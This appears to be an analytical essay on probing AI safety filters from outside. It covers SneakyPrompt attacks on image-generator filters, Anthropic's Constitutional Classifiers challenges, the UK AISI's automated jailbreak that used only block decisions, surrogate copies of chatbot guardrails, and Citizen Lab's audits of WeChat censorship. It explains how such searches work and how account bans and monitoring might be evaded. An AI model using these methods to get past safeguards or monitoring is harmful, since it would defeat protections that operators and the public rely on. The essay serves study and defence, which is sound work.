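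Yang and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how different two collections of pictures are, to check whether the pictures still showed what the attacker wanted. Measured against a large set of real explicit images, Stable Diffusion's unfiltered explicit pictures scored 113 and its pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. Pictures that got past Stable Diffusion's own filter scored 132. The first pictures that got past DALL·E 2's filter scored 187, and those from reused prompts scored 243, closer to the cat-and-dog score than to the unfiltered explicit score. Some of that gap may come from DALL·E 2's different style, but the 57% success rate probably still overstates how often the attacker got a useful result.

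Other methods did worse. On Stable Diffusion's own filter, trying substitutes at random took an average of 1,094 queries to find one that passed the filter and kept the picture close enough to the original. Two simpler searches guided by the local text encoder took 189 and 405 queries and failed more often. Three general-purpose programs for fooling text classifiers needed only 28 to 43 queries and nearly always succeeded, so this filter was not hard to bypass.

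DALL·E 2 was much harder to attack, and the same three programs succeeded at most 1% of the time. Rando and colleagues' handwritten prompts got past Stable Diffusion's filter in a third of attempts, but none got past DALL·E 2's.

### What the block decisions contributed

SneakyPrompt learns from more than block decisions. When the service blocks a prompt, the program receives a small penalty that depends only on how many queries it has used, so the service has given it one bit of information. When a prompt passes, the program scores how well the returned picture matches the original request. This score helps the attacker find a picture that fits the request but gives no information about the filter. Tools on the attacker's own computer also narrow the search before the first query.

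One variant separates these sources fairly well. It ignores the returned pictures, uses the local text encoder to discard candidates whose meaning has drifted too far, and stops at the first prompt that passes the filter, so the service contributes only block decisions. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, this variant found a passing prompt 96% of the time, with an average of 2.2 queries. The pictures were less faithful (a distance of 169 instead of 132), and reused prompts passed 55% of the time instead of 69%. The returned pictures therefore improved the results, but an attacker who only needed a prompt to pass could do without them.

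An average of 2.2 pass-or-block answers carries at most 2.2 bits, far too little to describe the filter's boundary. Most of the guidance must have come from general information about language in the local encoder, which an operator can't remove. The attacker doesn't need the service's encoder. When Yang and colleagues gave the program Stable Diffusion's own encoder, the average number of queries barely changed, from 9.5 to 9.6.

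The amount of information in each answer limits someone trying to copy a filter, but it therefore matters much less to an attacker who has good guesses and faces a weak filter. Making block decisions less informative would hardly slow an attacker who needs only two. It is unclear whether this holds for stronger filters, because Yang and colleagues report the variant only against Stable Diffusion's own filter.

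An operator could have noticed the standard attack, because it sends many versions of one forbidden prompt in a row, often with several blocks among them. The filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and the text classifier gave the original prompts an average of 0.976 and the successful rewordings an average of 0.482. The attacker never saw these scores, but an operator who logged them could look for a series of blocks followed by a similar prompt that scored just under 0.5.

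Yang and colleagues tested one countermeasure, a rule that rejects any prompt containing a non-English word. Their program then needed about three more queries on average, but the success rate of one of the general-purpose programs against Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 100% to 36%. Such a rule would also reject every prompt from customers who write in another language.

They also suggest that larger filters are more robust, because the largest one they tested, a text classifier with about 67 million parameters, was the hardest open-source filter to bypass. The evidence for this is thin, since the image classifier using CLIP took more queries to bypass than the other image classifier, despite having about a tenth as many parameters.

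The paper's reviewers objected that DALL·E 2 was the only closed filter in the study. Yang and colleagues replied that many other services had no well-documented programming interface or charged too much. They also reported their findings to Stability AI, which said it would like to develop stronger filters with them, and to OpenAI, which did not respond.

### Newer systems and newer attacks

OpenAI's current image system runs several checks in a row, and 1.09% of the adversarial prompts in the company's own test got a violating picture past them. Outside researchers report much higher figures for other recent systems. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) describes attacks on several current image generators that used prompts in ordinary language, without access to the models' internals or automated optimisation. The highest success rate for any model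 and type of attack was 74.47%. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 1.09%, which is an average over a fixed set of prompts on one system, with OpenAI deciding what counted as a violation.

Attacks of this kind gain little from block decisions, because a person can write such a prompt without seeing how the filter responds. Filters that look for forbidden words or familiar phrasing are the most vulnerable to these attacks. The paper attributes its results to the gap between filtering the surface of a prompt and understanding what the user intends.

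*PLA* (Lyu, 2025) describes an automated attack that learns its prompts with only black-box access to the image generator. The attack reportedly bypasses both prompt filters and checks on the finished picture more often than earlier methods.

The basic design of filters has changed less than the models they guard. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, say that most safety checkers still either screen the prompt before generation or classify the image afterwards. An attacker can therefore focus on whichever stage is unprotected. Some of the attacks Han and Lee consider interfere with the generation process itself, which someone running the model on their own computer can do but a customer of a hosted service normally cannot.

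Han and Lee's proposed remedy works while the image is being generated. Generators of this type start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the likely final image can be estimated at each step. A small classifier scores that estimate, and when the score is high, a trained agent steers the process away from explicit content without changing the generator. They report that this beats existing methods for safe image generation on both ordinary and adversarial prompts.

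The sender would then always receive a picture and would have to judge from its content whether the system had intervened, so SneakyPrompt would lose the clear pass-or-block answer it uses. But the small classifier is trained on the scores of two existing ones, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, so it is likely to miss what they miss.

### Services that ban accounts

Researchers ran most of these experiments on filters they had installed themselves. These tests measure a filter's errors well because every query gets an answer and nobody intervenes. On a commercial service, the operator may suspend the account partway through a search, and the operator can't work out from an average query count how many attacks a suspension would have prevented.

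In 2023, Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations. A limit of seven blocks would probably have stopped many searches against DALL·E 2 and missed a substantial minority. If each query had the same 1 in 24.5 chance of ending the search successfully, about a quarter of searches would finish within seven queries. This estimate is rough because the real odds change as the program learns, and some searches never succeed. The same limit would have stopped very few searches against the list of forbidden words, where 2.3 queries were enough on average.

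Suspending the account that found a passing prompt doesn't disable the prompt. Anyone else could have used it on DALL·E 2 until OpenAI changed the filter. An attacker can also avoid bans by practising on a free copy of another filter. This doesn't always work. Rando and colleagues' prompts all failed against DALL·E 2, but people had written them by hand for a weaker filter.

Testing a live service from outside is also difficult because an operator may treat an account differently after a series of suspicious requests. A researcher who sees more blocks late in an experiment can't tell whether the prompts got worse or the operator became stricter with the account. The operator can tell, so a developer who takes part in the test, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers for chatbots, can measure the filter separately from account penalties.

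## Tests of commercial chatbot filters with the developers' cooperation

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outsiders attack their chatbot filters without the account bans that would stop ordinary users. The best-documented tests are of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block requests for help with weapons. In February 2025, hundreds of people attacked them by hand for a week, and one team found a method that bypassed them on every question. A year later, a British government team reported that a program had also broken them, using only block decisions as feedback and queries that cost about $330.

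### How the classifiers work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) mainly worry about people without scientific training who want a chatbot to guide them through making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These people need detailed answers to many questions and usually can't tell whether the answers are right, so a jailbreak that works once is of little use to them. The researchers therefore designed their classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single attack text that works on many different harmful requests.

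The original system has two filters. An input classifier reads the prompt. An output classifier scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) while the model is still writing. Write *x*<sub>1</sub>…*x<sub>j</sub>* for the first *j* tokens. The score estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, including the part the model hasn't written yet, and the filter cuts the answer off at the first *j* for which

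*s*(*x*<sub>1</sub>…*x<sub>j</sub>*) > *t*.

When the cut-off works properly, an answer gets through in full only if its score never exceeds the threshold. In an early test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error.

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language for what to allow and what to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes example requests and answers that fit these rules. Sharma and colleagues then translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add harmless text from contractors so that the classifiers learn what not to block. The developers can edit the rules and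 generate new training data if a new danger appears.

Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

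These overheads are for an improved version. The first human testers faced a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, so their failure to break it doesn't show that the improved version was equally strong.

### The challenge of February 2025

Anthropic first tested the prototype by inviting 405 people to try to jailbreak it, of whom 183 took an active part. It gave them two months and ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at more than 3,000 hours. None of the testers got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

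The company then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants could see which messages the system blocked and what the model wrote when it answered. They could also submit an answer to an automatic grader, which compared it with one from an unguarded model to decide whether it was detailed enough.

The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours, an average of roughly 900 chats and 11 hours each. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, because the method involved feeding parts of the answer to the model. The other two needed more than one method to get answers to all eight questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

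Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real weapon-maker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on its live service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers once someone found a weakness. The four successes came late, so an update partway through the week might have prevented some of them.

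### The successor

The first system's main weakness was that it judged prompts and answers separately. If a request sets up a code, the answer can look harmless to a filter that has not seen the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. The new system was stronger but needed 50% more compute.

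They reduced the extra computation by checking in two stages. The first stage uses little compute, checks every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more. Because the first stage never refuses anything itself, many false alarms are acceptable. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot has already computed internally while writing its answer. The second stage combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the separate classifier.

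The table compares four systems that paid testers attacked by hand. A "serious break" is an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
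| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a lot of computing. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add only about 1% to the computing needed to run one of the company's larger models. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the first row of the table, which is for a later build of the 2025 design.

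The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. If it were no harder to break than the system in the first row, a result at least as good as one break in 198,000 attempts would still occur about 15% of the time. Questions and rewards also differed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 1,736 hours of work on the final system produced no universal jailbreak. But they say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe. The paid testers had found none for that system.

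Earlier work had suggested that automation would matter. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* described a system built by government testers that improved a weak jailbreak step by step into a universal one. A person still had to supply the initial jailbreak.

### An automated search that saw only blocks

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced a method that Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. A program repeatedly alters a piece of text placed in front of a harmful question and uses the filter's block decisions to choose which alterations to keep. The program gets only hard-label feedback, meaning one bit per query that shows whether the filter blocked it. Trying texts at random failed even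 against a simple filter, because a series of queries that are all blocked gives almost no information.

AISI ran the program in November 2025 against the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding OpenAI's GPT-5. The questions were about biological misuse. A score is the share of specific technical details on a prepared list that the model's answer contained. "Best of 50" is the highest score in 50 tries at the same question.

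| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score before | Average score after | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 0% | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Same, with basic extra prompting | same search | same search | 0% | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 0% | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The resulting texts were universal jailbreaks. The program developed them on a small number of questions, and they also got answers to questions it had not used. Both companies told AISI that they knew of no earlier automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks against their filters without starting from a human-written attack. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard.

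The averages leave out attempts that produced an empty answer, so they overstate how much a user would get from a typical attempt. The two companies' scores also can't be compared, because Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system and AISI wrote a separate set for GPT-5.

The 660,000 queries are more than twice the number of chats that all 339 participants sent in the public challenge. At the participants' pace, one person would have needed about 8,000 hours to send them. The program's advantage was that it sent them quickly and cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems by the number of breaks per thousand attempts, but a low number is less reassuring against a program that can make hundreds of thousands of attempts for a few hundred dollars.

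SneakyPrompt could get past Stable Diffusion's weak filter with about two block decisions. Here the filter was strong, and block decisions guided the probing. Limiting what a block reveals could therefore matter much more for a strong filter than for a weak one.

### Four qualifications

AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. Its public summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, states that repeated flags on a standard account would probably get it banned. The $330 therefore covers only the queries, and an ordinary attacker would probably also have to pay for replacement accounts. Suppose half of the 660,000 queries were blocked, which is about the share that Debenedetti and colleagues found in older attacks on image classifiers. If the operator closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. The block rate and the ban threshold are guesses, but the accounts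 would probably cost far more than $330.

The $330 also excludes labour. AISI needed months of research and development to build the attack, and a researcher at a leading company then took several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop people with less skill, less time and fewer queries.

Davies and colleagues withheld some details of the algorithm and published neither code nor any text that works against the commercial filters. To check whether this made a difference, they watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. This protection is likely to fade. The main idea is a natural one, so they expect that skilled attackers are already exploring similar ideas.

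The program also attacked only the filter. Chatbots are themselves trained to refuse harmful requests, and AISI got around that training with a simple human-written jailbreak. AISI considers this much the easier part. But the attack on the whole chatbot was not fully automatic, and an attacker would have to find another jailbreak if that one stopped working.

Davies and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test filters whose decisions vary a lot at random, so it is still unclear how such noise affects this kind of search.

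### How the companies responded

AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before it published. Both reproduced the attack with the institute's help and had developed measures specifically against it by the time of publication. AISI did not describe these measures in its summary, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

Three months later, Anthropic researchers still called it the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the attack against the company's deployed classifiers and got 135 attack texts from a single search. They tried these on 25 harmful biology prompts with each of three Claude models. For each model, between 92% and 100% of the prompts (23 to 25 of the 25) got past the latest deployed classifier. This was an exchange classifier, a newer design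 that reads the prompt and answer together.

Zhu and colleagues mainly studied whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Many do, because the model has to work through a disguise before it can answer the question. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on science tests, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think at length. AISI's attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%. The texts that worked best against the filter harmed the answers no more than the others did. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading answers when they argue that a model is safe to release.

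However, the test measured whether finished attack texts pass the filter, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's countermeasures failed. If the countermeasures work by detecting the search or closing the accounts behind it, they would not have affected this figure.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in the same month as AISI's result, lists other protections around the filter: repairing the jailbreaks the company finds, checking on users who are exempt from the filter, and searching for widely available universal jailbreaks. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a later edition, the company is starting to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can compare requests over time and detect campaigns whose individual requests look harmless.

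### Why a better filter isn't enough

Developers usually respond to a jailbreak by adding it to the training data and retraining the filter. This works against that particular text, but AISI's program generates new texts, and an attacker can run it again after the filter is retrained. A more accurate filter still has a decision boundary, and the sender can still see which side of it each query falls on.

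AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Each query in the search may look like an isolated failure or harmless nonsense, but hundreds of thousands of closely related queries, many of them blocked, do not resemble ordinary customer use. A filter that examines one request at a time cannot detect this pattern.

Someone who already has a finished text leaves far less evidence, since they could get an answer on the first try without being blocked. As with the prompts that SneakyPrompt found, closing the accounts used in the search doesn't stop the text from working. Monitoring is therefore most useful while the search is still running.

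It is uncertain whether operators can catch a search in time. *Building safeguards for Claude*, Anthropic's general account of its protections, says that the company investigates patterns of violations and may act against accounts. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies the different problem of customers copying a model by training on its answers, finds that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only afterwards. Attackers spread their queries over many accounts in different places, which makes the queries hard to link.

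Improving the filter still helps, because a longer search costs more and gives a monitor more queries to notice. The program needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter, compared with 25,000 to 30,000 against a simple filter that Davies and colleagues had made by giving a small language model written instructions. The tasks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much stronger Anthropic's filter is.

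### The ordinary attacker

A cooperative test can show that a weakness exists. AISI knew which filter it was attacking and when, the companies could check the result against their own records, and no ban cut the search short. The test also gives a rough minimum for the effort an attack takes, at least with this method, because bans would make the same search harder.

Because the testers were exempt from bans, these tests can't show how much harder an attack is when accounts can be banned, which is the question that matters for public safety. A realistic test would give the testers ordinary accounts and a fixed budget, keep the test secret from the monitoring team, and record how far the testers got before the operator noticed. The companies could run such tests and publish the results without describing the attack.

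Ordinary attackers also have some advantages over the testers. They can wait months for a filter to change, buy a text that someone else found, or look for a route that the filter doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, and about 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Over the same period, Anthropic's paid testers were attacking the classifiers and AISI was running its 660,000 queries, but neither exercise could have revealed that some traffic had no filter.

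## Reconstructing a filter's rules from outside

AISI's program only had to find texts that got past a filter, but working out the filter's rules requires testing many subjects and finding the reason for each block. The longest record of such work concerns WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies internet censorship, published the first systematic audit of the app's keyword filter, *One App, Two Systems*, in 2016. More recently, computer scientists have tried to automate the work by training copies of chatbot filters or by inferring what a classifier's labels mean.

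### Getting an answer from a silent filter

Chinese law holds WeChat's owner, Tencent, responsible for what its users post. In 2013 the app still notified senders when it blocked a message, and one version of the notice included the forbidden keyword. By June 2016 the app had stopped sending these notices. The message never reached the recipient and the sender saw nothing unusual, so a lone user could not observe the block decision.

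The researchers recovered the filter's rules by controlling both ends of each conversation. They registered two accounts to mainland Chinese phone numbers, one to a Canadian number and one to a US number. They sent messages from one account and checked which of the others received them. Only accounts registered to mainland numbers had their messages filtered, and the filtering continued even after an owner linked the account to a foreign number.

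A test of web links separated the effect of the account from the effect of the user's location. WeChat has a built-in browser that refuses to open some sites, and the researchers checked a list of the million most popular websites from three positions:

- a Canadian account on an American network
- a Chinese account on an American network
- a Chinese account on a Chinese network

The browser blocked 41 sites for the Chinese account on both networks and opened them for the Canadian account, so the account's registration caused the difference. About three quarters of these were gambling sites, and a fifth were news and media sites. Some other blocks were inconsistent between tests, so the researchers retested every site on which the three positions disagreed, preferring to miss a real difference rather than report a false one.

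South China Morning Post's *WeChat reportedly censors messages about coronavirus even when they're true* describes a simpler version with three accounts, which Citizen Lab later used to study messages about the coronavirus. One Canadian account sent a message to a second Canadian account and a Chinese one. If only the second Canadian account received it, a general failure of the service could not explain the result.

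### Finding the keywords

Some Chinese apps store their list of forbidden keywords on the user's phone, where researchers can extract all of it. WeChat keeps its list on Tencent's servers, so outsiders have to guess keywords and test them. Citizen Lab tested 26,821 keywords taken from other apps. In June 2016, WeChat blocked only two in one-to-one chat, both forms of the name Falun Gong, a banned religious group. In July, it blocked 174 in group chat, which reaches more people.

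Only 174 of the 26,821 keywords were blocked (about 0.65%), so testing them one at a time would have given an average of about 0.06 bits of information per query. The researchers instead pasted a few hundred keywords into one message. If the message arrived, none of them was blocked. Otherwise, they tested half the list at a time, which finds one blocked keyword among 256 in eight steps. By a counting argument, locating all 174 blocked keywords in this sample takes at least about 1,500 answers.

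Halving can fail when a rule needs several keywords together, because the split may put them in different halves and both halves then pass. WeChat had many such rules. It blocked a message containing "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement", although each passed alone. The words could appear anywhere in the message, so the rule also blocked one from a student with a birthday on June 4 who was reading a book about democracy movements. To find combinations they had missed, the researchers wrote a script that packed the whole sample into messages of up to 100 keywords, arranged so that every message should pass if they already knew all the rules.

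The 174 rules comprised 95 single phrases and 79 combinations:

| Subject | Rules found |
|---|---|
| The 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre | 96 |
| Other events | 5 |
| Criticism of the Communist Party, religious and ethnic groups, foreign media and similar political subjects | 51 |
| Communist Party officials | 21 |
| Sex | 1 |

The last row is informative because the sample included thousands of keywords about sex, drugs, weapons and gambling that other apps had blocked. WeChat evidently had different priorities for its keyword filter. The count of 96 rules about Tiananmen is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how many such phrases the other apps' lists contained.

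### When testing changes the filter

Pictures need a different approach because there is no existing list of banned pictures to start from. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) studied Moments, the WeChat feed where users share posts with their contacts. The researchers posted each picture from an international account and looked for it from a Chinese account 60 seconds later. They found two filters, one that checks any text in the picture for banned keywords and another that compares the picture with a list of banned images.

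Tencent also sells a classifier that recognises subjects such as weapons and crowds, so the researchers tested whether WeChat was using it. They uploaded Tencent's sample pictures for that product, and all passed. They then altered 15 blocked pictures, moving most of the pixels but keeping the subject recognisable to a person. All 15 passed, while Tencent's classifier gave altered versions of the sample pictures the same labels as before. A filter that recognised subjects should have blocked at least some of the 15.

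The researchers also tested three candidate formulas for how the filter's text reader handles colour by checking which test pictures passed. Only one formula correctly predicted the results for all six colours they tried. They then used it to make 150 more pictures, and all of them passed. Citizen Lab published these findings both to explain the filter and to give people a way around it.

The next study, Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019), found that the researchers' own tests were changing the results. Comparing a picture with the banned images takes too long for live chat, so WeChat computes a short fingerprint of each file and checks it against an index of files it has already found sensitive. If the fingerprint is new, WeChat delivers the picture and analyses it afterwards. A banned picture saved as a new file therefore arrived the first time but not when the researchers sent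 it again seconds later.

This explained a mistake in Citizen Lab's earlier work. After the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, the group had reported that WeChat blocked fewer pictures in group chat than on Moments. But the researchers had sent many of those pictures only once, which added them to the index before any block could be seen. When they repeated the comparison in November 2018, WeChat still blocked 111 of the old pictures, 107 of them both in group chat and on Moments, two only in group chat and two only on Moments. It blocked 36 in one-to-one chat.

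The theory of evading classifiers assumes a fixed filter, but every query to WeChat could change its filter. According to Kenyon, writing for Citizen Lab, WeChat monitors international accounts to decide what to block for users registered in China, so tests from a foreign account could also change the filter.

Tencent also banned the accounts that ran automated tests, so the researchers moved to Qzone, another Tencent platform that seemed to block similar pictures. They uploaded every picture from public WeChat posts that had disappeared over six months, and found 220 that Qzone blocked, or 212 after removing duplicates. The largest groups were 75 pictures related to the Chinese government and 60 that referred to particular events, including 24 about a scandal at the Supreme People's Court. A few pictures were blocked for no obvious reason, such as a photograph of the primatologist Jane Goodall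 with a young chimpanzee.

To check whether Qzone was a fair substitute for WeChat, the researchers took 29 pictures that Qzone blocked and posted them on WeChat. Moments blocked 24 of them, and 27 were blocked on Moments, group chat or both. With so few pictures, the true rate for Moments could be from about 65% to 92%. The check included only pictures that Qzone blocked, so it can't show how many pictures WeChat blocks and Qzone allows.

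### Copying a chatbot's safeguards for $85

WeChat's rules are mostly lists, which an investigator can recover entry by entry. A chatbot's filter has no such list, so investigators usually train a surrogate model to imitate it. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report doing this to ChatGPT and two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek and Qwen3, and claim a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees.

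Yao and colleagues' surrogate was a small open model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It answered several thousand adversarial prompts, the commercial chatbot graded the answers, and further training used the grades as rewards. The prompts on which the surrogate and the chatbot differed most became the starting points for new ones. The $85 figure covers 600 rounds of training against ChatGPT, but Yao and colleagues don't give the number of queries. An operator could have noticed the search fairly easily, since each grading request combined the same long instructions with a prompt that was often an attack.

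This attacker received much more information than block decisions provide. The chatbot graded each answer from 0 to 6 in half-point steps, so with 13 possible grades, each query could reveal up to 3.7 bits. Its instructions were also to add points when an answer resembled the one it would have given, a comparison that a block notice does not include.

It is also unclear what the surrogate copied. Yao and colleagues use "guardrail" for both separate filters and safeguards built into a model. They saw only the final text and did not separate a filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. The grades were also the chatbot's judgments of answers it had not written, which may differ from what a filter would do with the same text.

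The rule-matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values in nine areas of ethics and philosophy, so it doesn't measure filter rules either. The surrogate's answers agreed closely with the chatbot's, but two chatbots trained to be helpful and polite might agree on many such questions anyway. Yao and colleagues don't discuss giving the open model the same test before training, which would show how much of the agreement came from the attack.

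The harmfulness of the surrogate's answers is a more direct measure. On jailbreak prompts, a separate moderation model gave ChatGPT's answers an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the surrogate's 0.201, eight times as high. The gap was smaller on prompts designed to override the chatbot's instructions, where ChatGPT scored 0.164 and the surrogate 0.219. A different judge, GPT-4o, rated the surrogate's answers to those prompts slightly safer than ChatGPT's. Yao and colleagues also report that "learning progress" rose to 1.0 over the 600 rounds, but their printed formula gives a higher value to a surrogate that has learned less. This may be a printing error.

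The experiment shows that cheap grades can make a small model's answers safer and more like a commercial chatbot's. To show that the small model had copied a filter, researchers would need to send the same new requests to both and count how often their pass-or-block decisions agree. Yao and colleagues instead tested whether a surrogate trained on one set of prompts still recognised attacks in another set.

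### Working out what a label means

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, hosts more than 106,000 text classifiers, and some have no description of what their labels mean. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for investigators who can see only the label such a model gives to each sentence. The tool generates sentences on a wide range of subjects, keeps those that receive a given label, and varies them to find a representative set. A language model then suggests a word or short phrase that sums up the set.

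Du and colleagues tested the tool on five public classifiers, which detect emotion, sentiment, spam, jailbreaks and toxic language. For each label, they generated 100 new sentences from the reconstructed set and ran the classifier on them. The classifiers assigned the intended label 92.24% of the time on average. The rate for the jailbreak label was among the lower ones, at 84%.

This figure measures whether the reconstructed set stays inside the label, but gives little indication of how much of the label it covers. In the earlier example of a site that blocks cat pictures, a hundred photographs of tabbies would score 100% without showing whether the site blocks the lynx or the fur hat. Du and colleagues reward variety when choosing their sentences, but they don't measure what share of the classifier's decisions the result explains.

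The tool's suggested descriptions were good for emotions, such as "joy, cheerfulness" for "joy", but poor for safety labels, such as "irrationality, trustlessness" for spam and "fulfillment, prerequisites" for jailbreaks. Someone who saw only "fulfillment, prerequisites" would be unlikely to guess that the classifier detects attacks on chatbots. The tool also had trouble finding enough jailbreak sentences, so the researchers gave it a ready-made collection of harmful text. An investigator who doesn't know what a filter bans would not know which collection to supply.

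They finished with a real model that has no documentation to confirm their answer, and concluded that its two labels stood for negative and positive sentiment. The sample sentences support this, since one label went to complaints and the other to praise. The numerical check was weaker, because the first label's similarity to "very negative" in a known sentiment classifier was 0.36, compared with 0.31 for its similarity to "not spam" in an unrelated classifier.

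### Whose conversations trained the filter

A filter's answers can also reveal information about the people whose conversations were used to train it. Companies are adapting safety classifiers to detect users in distress, and realistic training examples come from people who have disclosed a crisis. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied whether an outsider who already has a conversation can tell that it was in the training data. This attack doesn't reconstruct unknown conversations, but confirming that someone's conversation was included could reveal that they had sought help.

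The attacker compares two classifiers, the target and a reference trained on other data. If the target is much more confident than the reference about a conversation's correct label, it may have memorised that conversation. Confidence on easy examples reveals little, because both classifiers label them well. Hughes and colleagues therefore used a third classifier to select the conversations hardest to label, which lie near the decision boundary.

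On a classifier for emotional distress, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The existing method identified 3.5 times fewer, little better than guessing. These rates were measured on a mix of training and non-training conversations chosen because they were hard to label. If only 100 of 10,000 candidate conversations were in the training data, the attack would correctly identify 19 and wrongly flag 495 at the same rates.

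The attack also needs the probability that the classifier assigns to each label, so a block decision alone would not be enough. Hughes and colleagues ran it on classifiers they had trained themselves on public data, including conversations in which crowd workers sought emotional support, and not on any company's deployed filter. The leak appeared across four models and five datasets, and it got worse when the researchers repeated scarce training examples to increase their number. Paraphrasing the examples reduced the leak. Adding a little random noise to the classifier's scores also reduced it, though by an amount that varied between models.

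### Accountability and private practice

The case for outside probing is strongest when an operator hides its blocks. Most WeChat users could not have discovered the keyword filter without comparing phones. Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, describes social media as "windows on reality" for a growing number of people in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Researchers expose censorship on popular chat app WeChat*, and says possible distortion by companies or governments is a matter of public importance. According to Kenyon, Citizen Lab found during the pandemic that WeChat was blocking more than 500 keyword combinations related to COVID-19.

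Concepts recovered from Stable Diffusion's safety filter showed developers what it covered. Auditors could also use controlled pairs of requests to test whether a chatbot's filter treats different groups unevenly.

An accurate surrogate would also let an attacker run a search like AISI's in private. The operator would see only the queries used to train the surrogate and, later, the finished attack.

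The copy would have to be very accurate, however, because a search for inputs that it passes tends to find ones it misjudges, and the original may block those. None of the studies above tested whether attacks developed on a copy also work against the original filter, so the size of this risk is unknown.

An auditor needs much less precision than an attacker. A list of blocked subjects with error rates is enough to hold an operator to account, and an auditor can publish it without releasing a trained surrogate. Citizen Lab also published ways around WeChat's filter, which helped people whose political messages Tencent was blocking. Publishing equally specific findings about a filter for weapons questions would help people trying to get weapons information past it.

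### What an outside audit can establish

An investigator with two accounts and a control can prove that a service blocked a particular message for a particular kind of account on a particular day. Changing one feature at a time can then show what triggered the block. The investigator can gather this evidence without the operator's cooperation, and it can contradict what the operator has said.

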